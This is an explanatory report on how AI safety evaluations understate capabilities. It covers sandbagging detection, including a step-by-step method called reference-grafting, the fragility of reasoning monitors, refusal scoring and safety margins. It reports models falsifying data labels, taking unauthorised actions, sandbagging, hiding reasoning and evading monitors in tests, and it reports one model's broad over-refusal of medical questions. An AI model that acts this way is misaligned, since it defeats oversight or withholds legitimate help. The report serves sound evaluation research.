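The rates from different testers aren't comparable, because the tasks and settings differ. Even within one set of tests, a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting worse at recognising tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessors, but it was better at recognising tests when AISI asked it to. Given one real and one simulated conversation, it identified the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

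In preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. It had received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo's testing window was shorter than those dates imply.

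Apollo published results for GPT-6 Astra after three days of testing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised tests and Apollo had little time.

Believing that an environment is fake can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly thinks it is in a toy environment. In AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI was still investigating how far this influenced Astra's actions. It noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

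Testers who can read the reasoning can at least repeat the analysis without the runs in which a model mentioned a test. OpenAI did this for its 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. Astra's better result therefore can't be explained by the suspicions the models expressed, though it could still be explained by suspicions that didn't appear in their reasoning.

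### What token probabilities, checkpoints, activations and noise offer

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares most external testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. It argues that evaluators who can inspect a model's internals could find harmful capabilities that don't appear in its answers. Several kinds of access might help, but the results so far are mixed.

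Token probabilities show how close a model came to the right answer, but they don't reliably show whether it was underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested how well a model's confidence in its answers revealed sandbagging. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, confidence scored between 0.25 and 0.82. A measure based on the models' internal activity scored close to 1 on the same task.

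Intermediate checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. If a model starts to sandbag partway through, its score on some tasks should fall from one checkpoint to the next. Anthropic compared checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on around 200 tasks and found eight with a clear drop:

- On three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later versions refused more often. The helpful-only version still scored highly.
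- Two tasks in AI research were nearly too easy for the model and prone to cheating, and even the worst checkpoint did well on them.
- One cybersecurity score fell because of a quirk in how the model handled shorter contexts.
- On two further weapons-related tasks, refusals were rare and Anthropic had no clear explanation. After a brief investigation it thought that harmless variation was the likely cause.

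An outsider with access to only the final model could not have found any of these drops. The method would also miss a model that sandbagged equally at every checkpoint, or one whose growing ability offset what it was hiding.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes each token. Researchers can read them, trace how one affects another, or change them while the model runs. Anthropic used tracing to investigate a case that looked like lying. A tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model wrote that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic found that the model had already worked out the correct answer while reading the problem and had used that answer instead of the tool's output. Anthropic concluded that the model had not meant to deceive anyone, which it could not have determined from the text alone.

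To test for sandbagging, Anthropic recorded the model's activations for pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction in the network's internal space that is associated with evaluation awareness. Anthropic then suppressed activity along such directions while the model answered questions about practical biology. Scores on two sets of questions did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no evidence of sandbagging there.

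In separate tests, suppressing one of the four directions moderately increased the model's misbehaviour, mainly its cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Anthropic's tests may therefore understate how often the model would help such people in real use. But the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would have the same suspicion with real users.

This method reduces evaluation awareness without removing it. Anthropic also trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, and used it to look for awareness that the model did not express. The rate of unexpressed awareness was very high in a deliberately contrived blackmail scenario. Suppression nearly eliminated written mentions of a test, but this rate stayed fairly high. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each run and counted the run if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so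 a few mistaken descriptions could have inflated the rate. Even so, the biology scores may reflect some remaining evaluation awareness.

Adding noise is much simpler, and the tester needs no correct answers or examples. The tester makes small random changes to the model's weights, which normally should lower its score. If the mechanism behind the sandbagging is more fragile than the hidden skill, the score may rise instead. Le and colleagues credit Tice and colleagues with bringing out hidden abilities this way in 2024, but in the comparison Le's team ran on 11 models, noise recovered at most 3% of the hidden performance. A rise in the score is therefore a useful warning, but the lack of a rise is little evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

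### Reference-grafting

Earlier work on password-locked models had found that fine-tuning recovered hidden skills and that changing activations did not. Le and colleagues show that the second result depended on how researchers changed the activations. Their method, reference-grafting, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations on about 40 questions, once when it answers honestly and once when it sandbags.
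2. At each layer of the network, subtract the average sandbagging activation from the average honest one. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v*.
3. Measure how far the honest activations typically lie along *v*. Call this value *t*.
4. When the model answers new questions, replace each activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*. This sets its position along *v* to the honest value and leaves everything else alone.
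5. Do this at no more than five layers, chosen because changing them brings the model's answers closest to its honest ones.

On 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Two to five pairs of recordings were usually enough to find the direction.

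Earlier attempts added a fixed amount to the activations along a direction, which may not have moved them far enough. In one small model that Le and colleagues studied closely, accuracy stayed low until the activations had moved about 60% of the way to the honest value, then rose sharply.

Grafting gives the model no information about any particular question, so a higher score is good evidence that the model already had the skill. After fine-tuning, testers often have to consider whether the training taught the skill. Grafting with recordings from school science questions also recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge, so evaluators might not need dangerous examples to find the direction.

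The main difficulty is getting the honest recordings. Le and colleagues had the password, but an evaluator who suspects a new model of sandbagging may never have seen it answer honestly. When the researchers estimated the direction without the password, they recovered only about 28%. A direction taken from a model that sandbagged because of its prompt recovered almost nothing in a model that had learned to sandbag through fine-tuning.

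The method was also less reliable outside multiple-choice questions. It worked on three models specialised in programming, but recovered only 39% of a general model's hidden programming performance and made its output worse. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to sandbag in free-form answers, and grafting failed on three of the four usable versions.

Grafting failed completely on password-locked models with an added defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal state every time the model runs. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on these models. On a similar model from earlier research, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers checked only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was about 35%.

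Le and colleagues do not claim that grafting beats fine-tuning. Anyone who can edit an open-weight model's activations can also fine-tune it, and would get similar results. Grafting would be more useful for closed models, if a developer were willing to run it for outside testers or let them edit activations remotely. Nobody yet knows whether grafting would work on sandbagging that researchers did not build in.

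### How far to trust written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is not a record of its computation and may leave out what determined the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. Henselmans, Libert and Zwart tested Claude Opus models through the public interface and concluded that their extended reasoning does not explicitly reveal decisions that bear on alignment. Anthropic gave models a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one and told them not to look suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

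Researchers at OpenAI co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. Astra tends to write less and often omits or plays down the evidence a monitor would need.

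Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. Sol managed this in only 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 hardly ever did (1.7%). When asked to think about something other than the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a coffee mug and then answered correctly. When told to underperform on tests without being noticed, it could evade even monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

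OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside ordinary, unrelated text. Reading the reasoning should therefore still help on tasks that the model can't solve without writing out its steps. A long network attack is probably one such task, but a multiple-choice biology question may not be.

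However, models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the longest tasks Astra can complete half the time without writing anything down probably take a person between 15 and 40 minutes. Before Astra, the same researchers expected this figure to pass seven minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because many of their tests were too easy for Astra.

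Astra's design has raised a further concern because it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before each word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it does not yet know what did.

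The reasoning is still useful evidence. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only the models' actions. Much of the difference between Astra and Sol disappeared when Astra wrote at greater length, so testers can recover some of the lost information by choosing a higher effort setting. In a test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, Astra often evaded monitors given only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a sensitive monitor given both its reasoning and its actions.

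Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. The company trained one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning for 11,000 mathematics problems and another on paraphrases, which would have destroyed any hidden code. The two copies performed about equally well, so the information the model used was probably mostly in the plain meaning of the text, at least in mathematics.

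An admission in the reasoning is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. If a model writes that it will answer wrongly to avoid scrutiny, the score is clearly unreliable. If it writes nothing of the kind, that is informative only if the model would probably have written down such a plan, which is less likely with Astra than it was with Sol. OpenAI says the results show the importance of developing ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, and it is investigating monitors that use activations. Outside testers would need access to those activations to use the same methods.

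## How incomplete elicitation distorts the verdict

Developers compare test results with a warning threshold, so a score that understates a model's capabilities can lead them to release it without the protections it needs. Simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be and how long it can delay a warning.

### Refusals scored as failures

For example, a model that can solve 50% of the tasks in a test but refuses 40% of them at random scores 30% if the tester counts refusals as failures. Leaving the refusals out corrects the score to 50%.

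The correction works only because the refusals were random. Suppose that 60 of the tasks are routine and 40 are dangerous, and that the model refuses all the dangerous ones and solves 30 of the routine ones. The raw score is still 30% and the corrected score is still 50%, but both would be the same whether the model could solve all the dangerous tasks or none of them. Real tests of dangerous capabilities are more like this example, because developers design safeguards to block the most dangerous requests.

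Researchers treat refusals in different ways. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) finds no common protocol for handling them in research on AI persuasion. It explains that scoring refusals as zero describes the model as deployed, while excluding them describes the model when it complies. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals as wrong answers. That makes sense for an exam, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it would make a model that refuses everything look harmless.

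*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, notes that rewording a prompt can change whether a model answers at all. Two testers who word their prompts differently and both leave out refusals may therefore score different sets of questions, so the study also gives worst-case bounds.

For *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the public model through Anthropic's programming interface, and the model refused many of their questions. The table shows their four text-based tests. The possible range runs from the score if all the refused questions are counted as wrong to the score if they are all counted as right.

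| Test | Refused | Refusals counted as wrong | Answered questions only | Possible range | Best of three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 80–97% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 65–85% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 58–70% | 54.6% |
| RareBench (naming a rare disease) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 67% (4 of 6) | 0–100% | 27.7% |

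Fable 5 comes last on MedQA and PubMedQA if refusals count as wrong, and first if they don't. Neither score means much on RareBench, because the model gave only six usable answers there.

The refusals were not random. In MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. Even so, the corrected MedQA score is probably about right. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered the same 215 correctly, so the refused questions were probably easy for Fable 5 too.

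We can't assume the same for RareBench. Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused cases with a more neutral prompt, and Fable 5 answered 104 of 1,115. Its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of these, well above the other models' scores on the full test. But the model's own refusals determined which cases were scored, as the researchers acknowledge. Judging by the refusal rates in the paper, it answered about half of the 82 cases from one source and only two of the 624 from another. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they match its totals only for the neutral one.) The cases it answered from the first source were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, while those it refused from the second were mostly severe metabolic disorders in children.

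### Too few attempts

If a model completes a dangerous task with probability *p* on each attempt, *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in the pass@k formula. When *p* is 5%, a tester who makes ten attempts will miss the capability 60% of the time, and one who makes sixty will miss it 5% of the time. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

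The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that the results developers report for some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include whether a model succeeds within five attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all five 77% of the time.

When a tester sees no successes in *n* attempts, the rule of three puts the true success rate *p* below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Sixty failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of about 5%. The rule's limit is slightly too high for small samples, giving 30% after ten failures when the exact limit is 26%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete AISI's attack on a simulated corporate network in ten attempts, so it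 could still have had a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt.

Ruling out success by a persistent attacker takes far more testing. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 5,800 failures in a row. That is about 58 for each attempt the attacker can make (log 0.05 / log 0.95). At the $85 per long run that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, this would cost about half a million dollars.

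Even 5,800 failed attempts rule out success only under the conditions tested. If every attempt used a scaffold that discarded the model's memory, the tester has learned much more about the scaffold than about the model.

### How late the warning comes

Suppose a capability doubles every *T* months and testing finds only a fraction *f* of it. When the capability reaches the threshold, the test shows only *f* times the threshold. The capability has to grow by a further factor of 1/*f* before the test reaches it, which takes log₂(1/*f*) doublings. The delay is therefore

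*T* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

If testing finds half the capability (*f* = 1/2) and the capability doubles every four months (*T* = 4), the warning comes four months late. If testing finds a quarter, it comes eight months late. AISI estimated the best models' time horizons at about two hours with a small token budget and about 14 hours with a large one. If the larger figure is the true value, testing with the small budget finds a seventh of the capability (*f* = 1/7), and the warning comes about 11 months late with the same illustrative doubling time.

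This calculation assumes that capability grows steadily and that *f* stays constant. It also needs a scale on which "half the capability" is meaningful, such as time horizon. A success rate doesn't work because 60% can't double. The calculation also assumes continuous testing, so a developer that tests every six months could get the warning up to six months later. A constant *f* is perhaps the least realistic assumption, since AISI found that newer models gained more from larger budgets. A tester who kept to the same small budget would find a smaller fraction each year.

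Several minor shortcomings can together produce a small *f*. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine settings, such as the tools, the scaffold and the reasoning mode. If each one preserves 95% of the model's performance, 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% remains. With a four-month doubling time, the second case would delay the warning by just over five months. Multiplying the losses assumes they are independent, which the paper calls a simplification because a strong setting can make up for a weak one.

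Academic studies add a further delay because researchers often test older or smaller models. *Frontier Lag* compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't say when the tests were run, so the audit often had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The papers cover fields such as medicine, law and education. The audit did not repeat their tests on newer models, so we don't know how many of their conclusions would change.

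### Why most errors point towards "safe"

An attacker can use whichever method works best, but a tester tries only some of the possible prompts, tools, budgets and training methods. The tester's best result may therefore be lower than the best possible result, but it can't be higher. Refusals, too few attempts and outdated models also reduce what a tester finds. If a test had no other flaws, its result would be either correct or too low.

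The argument depends on the test measuring the right thing, and on every success in it being genuine. Neither is guaranteed.

### Errors that point towards "dangerous"

Leaked test questions, for example, can inflate a model's score. If 20% of the questions appeared in the training data and the model answers these from memory, then solving half of the rest gives it a score of 60%. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit of 255 studies that used ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed the models to about 4.7 million benchmark samples within a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, lists contamination and narrow tests among the problems that can make practical performance look better than it is.

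Test tasks are often easier than real work, partly because they are shorter. If a hypothetical model completes each step with 90% probability and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a five-step task 59% of the time and a 20-step one only 12% of the time. Its result on the short task would be a poor guide to the long one, although current models often do recover from mistakes. Cheating can distort results even more. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 24 times as high when cheating counted as success as when it counted as failure.

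People can also treat a knowledge test as a measure of practical ability. In Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95.0% of the multiple-choice medical exam questions correctly, but when it had to name a rare disease from a list of symptoms, its first answer was right only 27.4% of the time. Rare diseases are harder, so the format explains only part of the difference. Answering either kind of question is also very different from treating a patient, just as answering a question about a pathogen is very different from growing one in a laboratory. For AI research, a developer can compare a model's benchmark scores with its results on real tasks from the developer's own staff, which outsiders normally can't do.

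A tester who tries many methods and reports the best score without checking it tends to overstate the model's ability. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and each has a true success rate of 50%. On 100 questions, the best of them will score about 59% by chance. The tester can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its success rate on another.

We shouldn't expect errors that overstate a model's capabilities to cancel out errors that understate them. A model could easily score too high on leaked biology questions and too low on a long network attack, and the average of the two scores would be wrong about both capabilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access reduces errors in both directions, because evaluators with more time and information can repeat their tests and put the results in context.

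In tests for dangerous capabilities, wrongly concluding that a model is safe is usually worse than wrongly concluding that it is dangerous, because a developer can relax a safeguard more easily than it can undo an attack. But false alarms also do harm, because broad precautions can block legitimate uses. Fable 5, for example, refuses to diagnose almost any rare disease.

### Safety margins in developers' policies

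If testing probably finds only part of a capability, a developer can use a margin *m* and act when the measured capability reaches 1/*m* of the threshold. The remaining delay is *T* × log₂(1/(*m* × *f*)), and a negative value means the developer acts too early. In the illustration with *f* = 1/2 and *T* = 4, a margin of 2 removes the delay. With the same margin, the developer acts about seven months late if *f* is really 1/7, and four months early if the tests find everything.

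The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company dropped two fixed numbers, a sixfold buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation. It replaced them with general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. The May 2025 version of the policy allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards.

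Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no numerical buffer either. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their safeguards keep risks low. It also says Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A developer that adds protections whenever it can't rule out a danger has an unquantified safety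 margin, whose size depends on how much evidence the developer requires to rule the danger out.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The margin must be "appropriate" and account for under-elicitation, later improvements in the model and possible safeguard failures. Signatories must also explain to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable with that margin, and under what foreseeable conditions their reasoning would no longer hold.

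### Can measured gaps justify a margin?

A developer can choose a margin by looking at how wrong earlier tests were. Under the EU code, a margin should take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The developer could record what it measured at release, compare this with the best result anyone later got from the same model, and base its next margin on the difference.

The gaps measured so far vary too much for one number to cover them. Extra training greatly raised gpt-oss's biology scores but hardly changed its hacking scores, and larger token budgets helped far more in mathematics than in software engineering. If Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was a multiple of training compute, leaving out one of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed could have used up most or all of it. A developer that already used the common techniques would have needed a smaller buffer.

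A separate margin for each field would be easier to justify, but there are few past cases to base it on. Suppose a developer has done ten hacking evaluations, and later work never found more than four times the measured capability. A margin of 4 would have covered all ten, but by the same calculation as for ten failed attempts, up to 26% of future evaluations could still have a larger gap, even if future models resemble past ones.

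The later work may have missed something as well, so a measured gap is also a minimum. Password-locked models are an exception, but results from them may not carry over to ordinary models.

Redwood Research accepts incomplete elicitation as long as the safety margin accounts for it. Anthropic had good reason to abandon a single buffer, but outsiders can't check whether a model is "sufficiently far away" from a threshold unless the company explains how it judged the distance. One policy examined by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods but did not show empirically that they matched what attackers would do. It scored 50% on that criterion. A developer could do better by publishing its estimate of the elicitation gap in each field, with the cases it used, and revising the estimate when someone elicits more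 capability from an old model.

### What a negative result has to state

The EU code already requires much of the necessary information. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources they gave their internal and external evaluators. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which could reveal refusals or a broken tool that would not be visible from the score alone.

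Academic papers often leave out even basic details about their tests. According to *Frontier Lag*, only 18.4% of the full papers it examined gave the date of the tests. Among the full papers on reasoning models, 21.2% said whether reasoning was switched on. Yet the audit estimates that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. It proposes a 13-item reporting checklist and suggests that journals and funders enforce it.

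For a test of dangerous capabilities, a reader needs at least the following:

| What to state | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the test | Whether the result applies to the current model |
| Active safeguards, and the number of refusals and blocks | Whether the model failed or never tried |
| Attempts and successes for each task | How high the true success rate could still be |
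| Tokens, time and reasoning effort allowed | Whether the attempts ended too early |
| Scaffold, tools and memory | Whether the software held the model back |
| Training method, examples and number of steps, or that there was no training | Whether someone able to train the model could get more out of it |

The claim that a model "cannot carry out a network attack" is too vague to support a decision. A better report would include the test conditions and results. In an invented example, evaluators tested the release version in March with its classifiers off, and it never refused but failed all 60 attempts at one simulated attack. Each attempt used the developer's recommended scaffold and had a budget of 100 million tokens, and nobody trained the model for the task. A reader could infer that the model's success rate on that attack, under those conditions, was probably below 5%. The reader would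 also know that an attacker with a hundred attempts might still succeed, and that the result doesn't cover anyone who can retrain the model.

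## What only the company's own models and records show

Even a well-documented test covers only the model the tester received, and a company may not release its strongest models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and dates the end of their training runs to July, August–September and September–October. Someone who tested every public model in early November would have missed all three, even with unlimited time and money.

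### What no interface can show

Outsiders also can't see trends in how a company trains its models. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power to train them, and partly because better methods and data make training more efficient. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency. An outsider who sees progress that fits a 12-fold yearly increase in effective compute can't tell whether the company used six times the computing with twice the efficiency, or three times the computing with four times the efficiency. The larger efficiency gain in the second case would be a reason to ask whether AI had begun to do the research.

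Companies can choose to publish such trends. In November, OpenAI showed how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

Company staff may also see what a model can do with a large budget long before an outside tester does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.6, so the median researcher's daily use would pay for 28 runs, nearly three times the ten attempts AISI usually allows.

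Company records also show incidents and how long they lasted. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post on ai.rud.is. A user who happened to ask the right question might have found such a gap, but could not have found out when it began. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also recommends that assessors examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misbehaviour, something they can't learn from the finished model.

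### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of such records so far. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what they could see:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount the AI agents spent on them
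- the history of training efficiency, and the computing used for training in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which improvements
- code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the most about the subject spent substantial time collecting data for METR and commenting on its work. METR probably couldn't have made sense of the records without them, but their involvement also means that company staff helped choose and explain the evidence.

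METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure is the yearly rise in scores after October 2025 divided by the yearly rise before then, so an error in either rate changes it.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and the team still disagreed among themselves. They saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more, so they were not confident about this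 either.

### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic had published lower estimates that autumn. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the acceleration as 1.5 or more, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave it as about 1.7. METR said its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

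An increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small next to an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump and a lasting increase in pace look the same until there are results from later models. The internal models supplied those results, and thezvi thinks they rule out a single jump. They do make it less likely, though a year of scores from one company is a short series.

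Internal records also show when a company finished training a model. Outsiders usually know only when it was released, so they can mistake a shorter delay between training and release for faster progress. Suppose a company's best model improves by ten points a year, and the delay shrinks from six months to three over a year. The public will see 15 months of progress in those 12 months, or 12.5 points, although the company's rate of progress hasn't changed.

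Public scores do show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the industry's pace to April 2024, when developers began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it covers a time when the whole industry was already moving faster. One reason METR gives for why the estimate could be too high is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If a more normal pace would have been 25% faster, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

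### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. The company's records made METR confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which excluded the most obvious alternative explanation.

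Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think a large part of the speed-up probably came from putting in money and other resources faster. They did not settle how large AI's share was. Their view need not contradict METR's finding, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR saw Anthropic's figures for several of these inputs, but readers can't check how it weighed them.

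Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. For example, if half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and half to waiting for experiments that it can't speed up, the whole project will go only about 1.8 times as fast.

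Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected to an earlier claim of this kind. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be as well off with no AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that the models were worth that much. METR (2026) separately surveyed AI users, whose median self-reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. People may do more with AI because it makes extra tasks easier to take on, and those tasks are often less valuable.

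Outsiders can try to estimate how much coding agents increase research output from what a company publishes. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. In one standard economic model, research output depends on code raised to the power *s* and on everything else raised to the power 1 − *s*. If *s* is one third, eight times as much code doubles output. If half of the new code is padding, output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Other METR staff disagreed with Kwa, who noted that his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

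### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed list of data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could present its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, given the stakes.

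Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reprints a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

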